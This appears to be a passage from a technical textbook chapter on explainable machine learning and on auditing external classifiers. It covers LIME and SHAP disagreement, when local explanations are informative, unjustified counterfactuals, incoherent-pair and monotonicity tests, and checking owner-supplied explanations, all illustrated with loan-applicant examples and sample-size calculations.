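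### Comparing methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Almost all routinely used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement by which features came top, in what order and with what sign. They didn't count different numbers alone, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. By that standard, LIME's 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 for Dina agree with SHAP's 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

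Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. LIME and SHAP had 95% of their top patches in common for photographs divided into patches. The methods agreed much less on a classifier of news articles. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

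When two explanations disagree, we can't tell from that alone which is wrong, and both may be right if they compare the applicant with different people. Agreement is also weak evidence of how the model works. When the auditor in the previous section kept Ben's postcode fixed, LIME and SHAP both gave every feature a score of zero, and neither revealed the postcode rule.

The comparison is more useful when the auditor already knows the right answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) trained an EBM on a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack, then compared LIME and SHAP with the EBM's exact overall feature importances. SHAP's rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's τ) reached 0.87 with 500 samples, meaning it ordered about 93% of feature pairs correctly.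 LIME levelled off at about 0.63, or 82% of pairs.

An auditor can run the same trial on a transparent model before using a method on a black box. But an EBM is an easy test for SHAP, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, apart from sampling error, when a model just adds up separate curves. A good result on an EBM doesn't show that SHAP will work well on a network with complicated interactions. A model's accuracy doesn't guarantee good explanations either. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on 32 datasets and found that the quality of explanations depended mainly on the complexity of the data and the distribution of the features.

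### Changing the features that the explanation lists

An explanation that lists the most important features implies that changing them will change the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard tests of this. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction falls without the top features, which should be a lot, and sufficiency measures how much it falls with only those features, which should be a little.

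Dina meets all three of Model A's conditions. She would keep her loan if she failed either the debt or the employment condition, but not if she failed both. A test that changed one feature at a time would therefore make debt and employment both look irrelevant. Her clean payment record isn't sufficient for the loan on its own, but it is sufficient together with her employment.

The result also depends on the replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing these values changed the ranking of six attribution methods. It also discusses how unfamiliar inputs can affect the result. For example, a photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may fall because the picture is strange and not because it has lost important information. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a good score applies only to the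 sequence of altered inputs that the tester used.

It is often better to test the exact claim someone wants to rely on. Suppose SHAP compares an applicant who earns €50,000 with a reference applicant who earns €20,000, and they differ in nothing else. The model gives them 0.7 and 0.2, so income gets an attribution of +0.5. This doesn't show that earning more would help the first applicant, because the attribution would be the same whether the model gave 0.8 or 0.6 to an otherwise identical applicant earning €55,000.

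Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They consider methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, and which treat each feature separately if the model does. Any rule for inferring from these attributions whether raising a feature will raise the output does no better than guessing on some models. The proof applies to any moderately flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. The methods also performed poorly in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived models.

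Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then querying the model many times to answer it. In the income example, though, one query at €55,000 is enough. Such tests show what the model outputs for the inputs tested, but an explanation usually encourages people to draw conclusions about other inputs too.

### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether those wider conclusions are ever justified. They start with a class F of models that the real model f could be, given what the reader already knows. Learning the prediction for an input x₀, and then its explanation, leaves two smaller sets:

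P = {models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

E = {models g in P for which the same explanation is correct at x₀}

The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is a positive probability that some model in P can produce a pattern of outputs that no model in E can. Otherwise, the reader can conclude nothing about the outputs on the sample beyond what already follows from the prediction. For example, an explanation that only repeated the prediction would be perfectly faithful but uninformative.

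For example, suppose Ana, whose debt ratio is 0.5, applies to a third bank that uses a neural network and approves scores of at least 0.5. She scores 0.40, and the gradient for debt is −2, so a rise of 0.01 in her debt ratio would lower her score by about 0.02. Here are two networks that fit this explanation:

| Debt ratio | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
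| 0.4995 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 0.50 (Ana) | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5005 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Network 1 is a straight line. Network 2 matches it within 0.0005 of Ana's debt ratio, then bends smoothly and slopes the other way. Cutting her debt ratio to 0.45 would get her approved by Network 1 but take her further from approval by Network 2. Testing more debt ratios doesn't remove the doubt, because the stretch that matches her gradient could always be narrow enough to fit between the tested points. The proof for gradients works the same way, starting with any model that gives Ana the right score and changing it only in a region around her too small to contain any of the sampled inputs.

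The main results are:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope | A function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
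| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | A tree with a known maximum depth, or a function with limited slope if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |

Unlike a gradient, SHAP uses inputs far from Ana, but her SHAP values still depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for altered applicants who share at least one exact value with her. If the features are continuous, another real applicant will almost never match her exactly on any of them. A deep enough tree can give that applicant a tiny branch with any output and compensate elsewhere to keep the average the same, so Ana's SHAP values don't change. This argument doesn't apply to Model A, whose three yes-or-no conditions allow only eight different applicants.

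The two exceptions are the nearest counterfactual and an anchor with a precision of exactly 100%. Every input closer than the nearest counterfactual must get the original decision, and every input that satisfies the anchor's rule must get the same decision. Both are informative even for trees of any depth, but they are hard to obtain. No fast search can guarantee the nearest counterfactual for an ordinary neural network unless P = NP, and sampling can't prove perfect precision. If 300 randomly chosen copies that satisfy a rule all get the same decision, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rule's precision is above 99%, but not that it is 100%.

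Collecting more explanations doesn't help either. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, as long as the anchors don't overlap.

This standard is demanding because it requires an explanation to rule something out with certainty. If the model could be any function, a thousand correct predictions wouldn't prove anything about the next one either, yet people sensibly rely on test results. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions.

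### Known limits on the model

Ana can infer more about the model's scores if she knows a limit on how it can behave. Suppose the third bank guarantees that the gradient for debt never changes by more than 20 per unit of debt ratio. The score at a distance t from Ana's debt ratio must then lie within ½ × 20 × t² of the straight line. At 0.45, where t is 0.05, it must be between 0.475 and 0.525. This rules out Network 2, whose gradient changes at a rate of more than 8,000.

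Limiting the slope alone isn't enough to make Ana's gradient informative about people close to her. The limit restricts their scores whether or not anyone knows her gradient, and the gradient could still reverse right beside her. A limited slope does help with a counterfactual. If a changed application scores 0.6 and the score can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance, every application within 0.05 of it also gets approved.

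A depth limit works by restricting the number of different outputs a tree can give. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. Ana's prediction accounts for one, so the tree could still give any outputs to seven other applicants. A counterfactual accounts for another leaf, leaving six. This makes the counterfactual informative, but it would be of little use to Ana. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, not as evidence that an explanation is useful.

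An outsider can't establish these limits with queries, since a sharp bend or a tiny branch could lie between any two tested inputs. The developer has to build the limits into the model, and the person reading the explanation has to know about them. This brings post-hoc explanation closer to explainability by design, because its reliability depends on a known constraint inside the model. The model can still be unreadable, since a tree of depth 12 can have 4,096 leaves and limiting a network's curvature doesn't make the network readable.

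The remaining difference is clearest in additive models. Someone with an EBM can read the whole curve for debt, while someone with only one applicant's SHAP values gets a single point on each curve. Günther and colleagues prove that such values are uninformative if the curves can have any number of steps, even though SHAP describes each contribution correctly. A bank could solve the problem by publishing the curves.

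### Counterfactuals with no training data behind them

Sharp local changes also occur in ordinary models. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing into another class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where no such example supports the model's prediction.

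To find these pockets, they measured the distance from each test case to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They sampled many points within that distance, linked neighbouring points that got the other class's label, and checked whether each linked group reached a training example, searching further out if necessary. With random forests of 200 trees, 37% to 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset, with the highest figure for data on rearrests. Logistic regression can't have such pockets, because its boundary is a single flat surface.

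Search methods usually found justified counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the rearrest data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals the methods found were justified. The worst result was 63%, on a small dataset of iris flowers.

An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful to the model, because the model does give it the other label. The danger for an applicant is that a slightly different application might fall outside the pocket, or that retraining might remove the pocket. An auditor who can only query the model can't run the test, which requires the training data. The auditor could instead use a separate set of real cases with known outcomes, but might then miss the example that justifies a counterfactual.

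Later methods such as P2CE and Counterfactual Training favour counterfactuals that resemble real records. This only partly solves the problem, because a counterfactual can be close to real cases and still lie in a separate pocket. Günther and colleagues give a similar example where a random forest's decision reverses again just beyond the counterfactual. They conclude that the counterfactual then provides only the label of a single point.

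### Debugging and exploration

Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as a rough guide for debugging a model or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. LIME explanations indicated that a classifier of online posts relied on the word "Posting". That finding didn't need a guarantee because word counts from the training data supplied the evidence.

If a network seems to diagnose disease from a watermark on X-rays, the developer can cover the watermark on 100 images and count how many diagnoses change. If none do, the developer has spent an hour or two on a false lead.

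## Auditing an external classifier's decisions for consistency

An auditor can test someone else's classifier without any explanation of its decisions, by submitting cases that ought to get the same decision and checking whether they do. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general principle that if inputs are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related too, even when nobody knows them. A classifier that breaks the relation is wrong about at least one of the inputs, although the test doesn't reveal which.

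Checking consistency is useful for credit decisions because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An auditor may not know whether an applicant deserved a loan, but can still require that identical applicants get the same decision.

### Incoherent pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, divide each input into two parts, x = (u, v), where u holds the permitted features and v holds all the others. Two inputs form an incoherent pair for a classifier C if they share the same u and

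C(u, v) ≠ C(u, v′)

For Model B, u is the payment record, the debt ratio and the time in the job, and v is the postcode. An auditor can submit each applicant twice, once from an excluded postcode and once from an accepted one:

| Applicant | Permitted features | Excluded postcode | Accepted postcode | Incoherent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | No missed payments, debt ratio 0.3, one year in job | Refused | Approved | Yes |
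| Dina | No missed payments, debt ratio 0.3, three years in job | Refused | Approved | Yes |
| Ana | No missed payments, debt ratio 0.5, one year in job | Refused | Refused | No |

Ana doesn't have enough points in any postcode, so no pair built from her application can reveal the rule. An auditor who tested only weak applicants would miss it.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a classifier has at least one incoherent pair exactly when its decisions depend on something outside the permitted list. If no such pair exists, an auditor could give everyone the same values for all other features without changing any decision, so the decisions don't depend on those features. Finding one incoherent pair therefore proves that the classifier uses something outside the list, as long as it doesn't answer at random and didn't change between the two queries.

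The proof depends on which grounds the list permits. A conflict over postcodes is a fault only if the list does not permit postcode. A permitted feature can also stand in for a forbidden one, and *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that models can discriminate in this way. Suppose the second bank replaced its postcode rule with a rule about distance to its nearest branch. If the list permits distance, no pair will conflict, even if the same people are refused loans.

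### Why one explained decision settles nothing

Suppose the second bank tells Ben that it refused him because he has been in his job for only a year. The explanation is correct only if the bank also refuses other people who have been in their jobs for a year, and Ben can't check whether it does.

Ben's refusal eliminates only half of the possible rules that use only Model A's conditions. The three yes-or-no conditions allow eight kinds of applicant, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, and 128 of them refuse someone with Ben's record. His refusal is also compatible with Model B's postcode rule. Le Merrer and Trédan prove in general that, for any single decision, half of all the classifiers that use only permitted features would have made the same one, so no explanation of that one decision can show that the real classifier is among them.

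If the bank approved another applicant with the same payment record, debt ratio and time in the job as Ben, then Ben's time in the job can't be the full reason the bank refused him.

### The audit step by step

1. **Write down the permitted features before querying.** Include the direction in which each one should count, which the later tests need. An auditor who writes the list after seeing the results can make almost any conflict disappear.
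2. **Draw base profiles at random from real applicants.** If the aim is to estimate how often conflicts occur, the sample has to resemble the people the classifier judges.
3. **Make a twin for each profile.** Keep the permitted features and replace all the others with those of another real person. Discard any pair in which nothing changed, such as a swap of sex between two men.
4. **Submit both twins close together in time.** Resubmit any pair that conflicts, in case the classifier gives random answers.
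5. **Count the conflicts and calculate a bound.** Four conflicts in 1,000 pairs give a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 1.0%.
6. **Trace each conflict.** Swap the replaced features one at a time to find out which of them changed the decision.

Replacing all the other features together saves queries, because one pair tests them all. If the auditor already suspects a particular feature, a targeted test is better. Suppose half of all applicants have enough points for Model B, wherever they live, and 3% live in excluded postcodes. A random pair conflicts if the applicant has enough points and exactly one of the two postcodes is excluded. The probability of this is 0.5 × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 2.9%. Random pairs would probably expose the rule within 156 attempts, but would identify only the excluded postcodes that appeared in those pairs. Submitting Dina's strong application once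 from every postcode in the region would identify all the excluded ones.

The number of conflicts can also reveal unfairness that doesn't show up in approval rates. Le Merrer and Trédan relate it to the four-fifths rule, a US employment standard under which a group's success rate shouldn't fall below 80% of another group's. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 profiles first as men and then as women, and the classifier approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, and at least 150 pairs must conflict. If instead 75 profiles were approved only as men and another 75 only as women, the ratio would be 1, but there would still be 150 conflicts.

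### The German Credit experiment

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard such pairs are to find in practice. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. The networks were about 77% accurate. The researchers treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign-worker status as the features that shouldn't count.

The audit set aside 50 customers and gave each one the sensitive features of each of the other 49, which made 2,450 altered profiles. Replacing all four features at once changed the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, while replacing one feature changed it in 0.27% to 2.27% of cases.

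A second test set one sensitive feature to a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100. This changed 8.09% of decisions, but many of the altered profiles were unlike any real customer. An auditor can use such profiles to prove that a feature matters, but they give a poor estimate of how many real people it affects.

These networks were ordinary classifiers trained on every column in the table, and nobody designed them to discriminate. The 4.25% also depends on which features are counted as permitted. Many lenders would include employment, as Model A does.

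### How many pairs an auditor needs

If a share p of all pairs conflict and the auditor draws n pairs independently, the chance of missing every conflict is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding at least one therefore requires

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 4.25%, this is 4.605 / 0.0434, or just over 106, so the auditor needs 107 pairs. With two queries per pair at one cent each, they would cost €2.14.

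Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 pairs for the same rate at 99% confidence. The formula gives 160 only at 99.9%, which also matches all their other figures, so they probably used the wrong confidence level.

| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
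| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

They also list 490 pairs for employment and 368 for age, but their rates imply the reverse, so they seem to have swapped the two figures.

I would treat 107 pairs as a minimum even for 99% confidence. The 4.25% conflict rate is an average over 30 networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 points. A network one standard deviation below the average, with a conflict rate of 1.12%, would pass a test of 107 pairs about 30% of the time, and the auditor would need 409 pairs to be 99% sure of catching it. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If an auditor makes 49 twins from each customer, as in the experiment, and some customers are like Ana, all 49 pairs from each of those customers are wasted.

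### What it means to find no conflict

If the audit finds no conflicts, the same formula gives the upper bound to report for the conflict rate. As with the test of an anchor's precision, 300 random pairs without a conflict put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 pairs put it below 0.3%. The bound never reaches zero, and Le Merrer and Trédan point out that only testing every possible input could prove that a classifier has no incoherent pairs.

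The bound also applies only to the population that supplied the pairs. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that if an auditor's population differs from the real one by a distance α, the estimate of a fairness measure can be wrong by as much as α. The same is true of a conflict rate. Suppose 5% of a bank's applicants are self-employed and the auditor's sample contains none. Every pair built from a self-employed person could conflict, and the audit would detect none of those conflicts.

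Auditors need a directed search to find rare conflicts. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on 200,000 positions that they rotated or reflected in ways that don't affect who is winning. On a scale from −1 to 1, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of positions, so an auditor would need about 5,100 random positions for a 99% chance of finding one such conflict. The researchers found up to nine times as many conflicts with a search that kept refining the positions with the largest disagreements. Because the auditor chooses cases in a directed search for being likely to conflict, they belong in a separate count and can't be used to estimate how common conflicts are.

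A classifier can be consistently wrong. For example, a bank that refuses everyone will pass every test in this section. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found the same problem in two families of leading language models that answered financial questions. Of their wrong answers, 60% were to questions on which the model's answers agreed at least 80% of the time when Zhang varied the question.

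### A stronger applicant must not do worse

Comparing twins, which are inputs identical except for a forbidden feature, shows only whether that feature affects the decision. A classifier can also use permitted features absurdly, for example by refusing someone because they earn more. A monotonicity test looks for such cases by improving a permitted feature and checking whether the decision gets worse.

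Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish two versions of monotonicity. Under the weak version, raising a feature while everything else stays the same must not lower the outcome. Under the strong version, a person with more of that feature must do at least as well as a person with less, whatever their other features are. Model A meets the weak version for all three of its features. It fails the strong version for time in the job, because it approves Ben after one year but would refuse someone with ten years and a missed payment. The weak version is appropriate for loans.

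Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. They gave it the records of 1,560 real defendants and ten altered versions of each, all clearly better or worse than the original. For 78 defendants (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers could tell that these decisions were wrong without knowing who deserved bail. They compared each original record with several altered ones, so the share of inconsistent pairs could be much lower than 5%.

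Sharma and Wehrheim found a more efficient way to look for violations:

1. Query the external classifier on random inputs and train a decision tree on its answers.
2. Use a logic solver to find pairs of inputs for which the tree breaks the rule.
3. Submit those pairs to the real classifier. If it breaks the rule too, the auditor has a proven violation.
4. If it doesn't, add its answers to the training data, retrain the tree and try again.

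The auditor doesn't have to trust the surrogate tree, because it is only used to choose which pairs to try. The evidence is the real classifier's decisions on those pairs. This method found violations in 68 of 90 models. Random testing that spread its pairs evenly over the possible inputs found them in 58, and a standard software-testing tool found them in 42. It makes sense to use more than one method, since the tree method missed nine models that the others caught. It missed them mostly because those models had learned so little from their data that a tree couldn't imitate them well.

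Ten of the models were trained in LightGBM with a setting that is supposed to guarantee monotonicity. The tree method found violations in two of them, and the other methods found none. An auditor should therefore test such a guarantee before relying on it.

A guarantee about a model can be hard to prove even with access to its weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that checking whether a standard kind of neural network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so no fast method works for every network unless P = NP. Once a violation is found, two queries are enough to confirm it.

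### Near-identical cases and repeated queries

Near-identical applicants should usually get the same decision, but they can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, such as Model A's debt threshold, so a single switch is not in itself a fault. A better test is to submit a series of applications that change one value by small steps in the same direction. If the decision switches once between 0.36 and 0.44, the auditor has found a threshold. If it goes from approval to refusal and back, the classifier has broken the monotonicity rule.

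The natural test for a text classifier is to reword a case without changing its meaning. Fluri and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicts violations in European Court of Human Rights cases. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only in cases where the predicted probability was already close to 50%. But when they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. They needed access to the model's internals to identify that fact. An auditor who can only query the model could reword each fact in turn, which takes more queries but doesn't require the owner to provide that access.

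Passing one consistency test is little evidence that a model will pass others. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events and checked whether its probabilities for an event happening and not happening added up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of questions. Instructing the model to consider both versions of a question together reduced this to 2.9%, but the share of questions on which rewording changed the forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

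Random answers complicate all these tests. If a classifier approves a borderline applicant 70% of the time, two identical applications get different decisions 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A conflict between twins might therefore have nothing to do with the features that differ. The auditor can submit each twin 20 times and compare the approval rates. A difference of 14 approvals to 13 is probably chance, but 19 to 2 is not. Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions to their forecasting models and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies. A lender that gives the same applicant different answers at random is still inconsistent, even if no forbidden feature is involved.

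To test whether the model has changed, the auditor can resubmit a fixed set of applications every month. If a new version decides 1% of applications differently, a random set of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one that it decides differently. After any change, the earlier bound no longer applies and the auditor should draw new pairs.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for a way to let the owner update the model without restarting the audit. They note that a full audit can take several months, and the owner may have good reasons to change the model in that time. An earlier proposal required the new model to give the same answers on all the auditor's test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that a set of cases large enough to prevent cheating would almost completely determine the model, so the owner could hardly change anything. In their approach,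 the owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to, and the auditor identifies which of those would leave the gap in approval rates between groups unchanged. This depends on the owner's cooperation, and keeping the gap the same doesn't guarantee that individuals are treated consistently.

### Testing decisions against precedent

To run the tests described so far, an auditor needs permission to submit invented applicants. An auditor who has only a file of past decisions will rarely find two applicants who match exactly, but can apply the legal principle that a stronger case must not do worse than a weaker one that succeeded.

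*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) turns this principle into a calculation, using John Horty's theory of precedent. Every feature has a direction; for example, lower debt is better. A refusal also sets a precedent for refusing everyone who is at least as weak on every feature. A decision is inconsistent if another decision in the file requires the opposite outcome.

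Suppose the second bank's file contains an approved applicant with no missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.35 and one year in the job. Ben has the same payment record and time in the job, and a lower debt ratio of 0.3. His refusal is therefore inconsistent with that approval, even though the two applicants aren't twins. The auditor can find this inconsistency from the file without submitting anything.

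The percentage of inconsistent decisions can be misleading, because one odd case can conflict with thousands of others. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the test to records of who was rearrested in Broward County and found that only 8% of the 5,873 cases were consistent. The case of one 49-year-old woman, who had no earlier offences but was rearrested, conflicted with those of 2,296 people who weren't. Rearrests are events, not decisions, so this result doesn't show that anyone decided inconsistently. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of the CORELS rule list, leaving out sex, every case was consistent. An audit would be more informative if it reported the smallest number of decisions that must be removed to make the rest consistent. If one weak applicant got a loan and 1,000 stronger ones didn't, all 1,001 decisions are inconsistent, but removing the weak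 applicant's resolves every conflict.

Missing features cause a more serious problem. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested the scores that COMPAS had given to defendants in the same county. Between 0% and 14% of the risk scores were consistent, depending on the type of score and how the researchers chose the direction of each feature. They concluded that the dataset probably lacked some information that COMPAS uses, such as drug problems. A younger defendant with more prior offences might correctly get a lower score than an older one with a much worse drug problem. This uncertainty arises only with files of past decisions, because an auditor who can query the classifier can hold every submitted feature fixed.

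The test worked better on COMPAS's recommendations for how closely to supervise each person, because these depend mainly on risk scores that are in the dataset. With the directions the researchers chose by hand, 84% of the recommendations were consistent with the original scores, and 100% with the same scores converted to a scale from 1 to 10. The conversion shouldn't increase consistency, because it should keep everyone in the same order. They traced the increase to errors in the data. For example, one man's score of 0.14 had become a 7, while another's lower score of 0.11 had become an 8. As far as they know, nobody had noticed this in years of research on the dataset.

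*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) proves that a set of cases is consistent exactly when some classifier of a suitable kind fits them all. If the auditor finds no conflicts in the file, an acceptable rule could have produced the decisions, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the bank used one.

### When the audited model's explanations save queries

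Explanations can make the search for conflicts much shorter if they are honest and come from the classifier under audit. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculate how much shorter for an auditor checking whether a classifier is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing it alone sometimes changes the prediction. An auditor testing random pairs needs about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) attempts, where ε is the share of pairs that conflict and δ is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With ε = 4.25% and δ = 1%, this gives 109 attempts, close to the exact 107.

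If a classifier is linear, an auditor can check whether it uses age by requesting a single counterfactual and seeing whether age changes, provided the counterfactual is reported honestly. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The boundary between its two classes is therefore flat, and the shortest way across it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the weights are 3 for income, −4 for debt and 0 for age, the nearest counterfactual might raise income by 0.3, lower debt by 0.4 and leave age unchanged. If age had a weight of 1, the counterfactual would change it by 0.1.

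This result holds only if the counterfactual is the nearest one by straight-line distance and the auditor knows that the classifier is linear. Model B is not linear. If Ana applied to it from an accepted postcode, an accurate counterfactual would show less debt or a longer time in her job, but not the postcode rule.

Even truthful anchors may give an auditor no new information. For example, a linear classifier might approve an applicant whenever the weighted sum of their features is above zero. Multiplying all the features by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the sum, so an auditor who has seen one decision already knows the decision for every such multiple. In the worst case, the anchor covers only those multiples, and the auditor needs as many queries as they would without anchors. Typical anchors are more useful. In an experiment on the Adult data, anchors that covered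 a box around each person let the auditor estimate a linear classifier's weights more accurately with less than half the queries.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path that each applicant follows. If the path doesn't test the suspect feature, the auditor changes another feature to reach a different branch, and continues until the suspect feature appears. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but the averages were far lower:

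| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, depth 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest types, depth 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit card default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

A tree can test a feature and then give the same label on both branches, so the auditor should still confirm the result with a pair of applications that differ only in that feature. All these savings also depend on the explanations being honest. If that is in doubt, random pairs are safer because they use only the decisions.

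### What a classifier that explains only itself can't contribute

A bank can confirm that Model A is consistent by reading its formula, but this doesn't help it audit Model B. Model A's explanations can't reveal a conflict in Model B's decisions, lower the bound on Model B's conflict rate or reduce the number of pairs the bank needs to test. The reduction in testing that Yadav and colleagues calculate requires explanations from Model B itself.

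A transparent model can help only after someone has trained it on Model B's answers, as Sharma and Wehrheim do with the decision tree they use to suggest pairs. The auditor still has to submit each pair to Model B.

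## Checking explanations supplied by the model's owner

Explanations from the audited model can save an auditor many queries if they are true, but an owner with something to hide can send plausible false ones. Suppose the second bank sends every applicant a letter with a decision and an explanation but lets nobody see Model B. Applicants, or a consumer group acting for them, can pool their letters and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. Their chances of finding a false explanation depend mainly on how many other applicants it applies to.

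### Comparing people who received the same explanation

The simplest check estimates consistency, Dasgupta and colleagues' term for how often people with the same explanation also get the same decision. Suppose a consumer group collects five letters from the second bank. Four of them give the explanation "no missed payments, debt ratio below 0.4, one year in the job". Three of those four applicants got their loans, and the fourth, Ben, didn't. The fifth letter gives an explanation that nobody else received.

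For each applicant, the group calculates the share of other applicants with the same explanation who got the same decision. This is 2/3 for each of the three approved applicants and 0 for Ben. Nobody else has the fifth applicant's explanation, so the method counts that case as 0. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4. The conflict between Ben's letter and the other three shows that the explanation leaves something out, but it doesn't show that the missing item is his postcode.

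This check can miss a false explanation. For example, the bank passes if it says it refused Ben because he had been in his job for under two years, and never gives that reason to anyone it approves. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore add a second measure, *sufficiency*, which covers everyone the explanation fits, including people who received a different one. If a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, every other photograph with a zebra should get that label too.

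The explanation given to Ben fails this second check. Suppose 80% of applicants have no missed payments, 50% have low debt and 97% live in accepted postcodes, and these features are independent of each other and of time in the job. Model B then approves 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 39%, of people who have been in their jobs for under two years, so the reason given to Ben leads to a refusal only 61% of the time.

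Both measures need explanations that cover several people. With eight equally common explanations, the error bound of Dasgupta and colleagues implies that 400 decisions keep the typical error in the consistency estimate to 0.1 or less. They also tested decision trees, using each tree's own rules as the explanations, so the true score was 1. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples, because many leaves had appeared only once or not at all. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor has too few cases.

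If no explanation ever repeats, checking more cases doesn't help estimate consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a perfectly consistent explainer and one with a consistency of 0.5 can then look identical on every finite sample. Numerical explanations rarely repeat. Exact SHAP values are perfectly consistent because they add up to the model's output minus a constant, but SHAP's estimated consistency on the Adult data was only 0.02 because hardly any two people had identical values.

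Rounding the values coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95, but on a chess dataset none of the five ways of simplifying the values raised it above 0.35. Rounding also changes the test, since two people with the same rounded values can correctly get different decisions.

### Explanations as regions with simple rules

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) drops the requirement that explanations be identical. It treats the explanation of an input x as a region R around x, paired with a simple rule g that should reproduce the classifier's decisions inside R. An anchor already has this form, because it describes a box in which the prediction should stay the same. Gradients and LIME fit less directly, as linear rules that hold in some neighbourhood of x. SHAP doesn't fit, because its values specify neither a region nor a rule.

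Three quantities describe such explanations:

- The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of real cases inside R on which the rule and the classifier disagree: Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R].
- The *explainability loss* is the share of all cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor chooses. An average would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.
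- The *locality*, λ, is the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers.

The audit works as follows:

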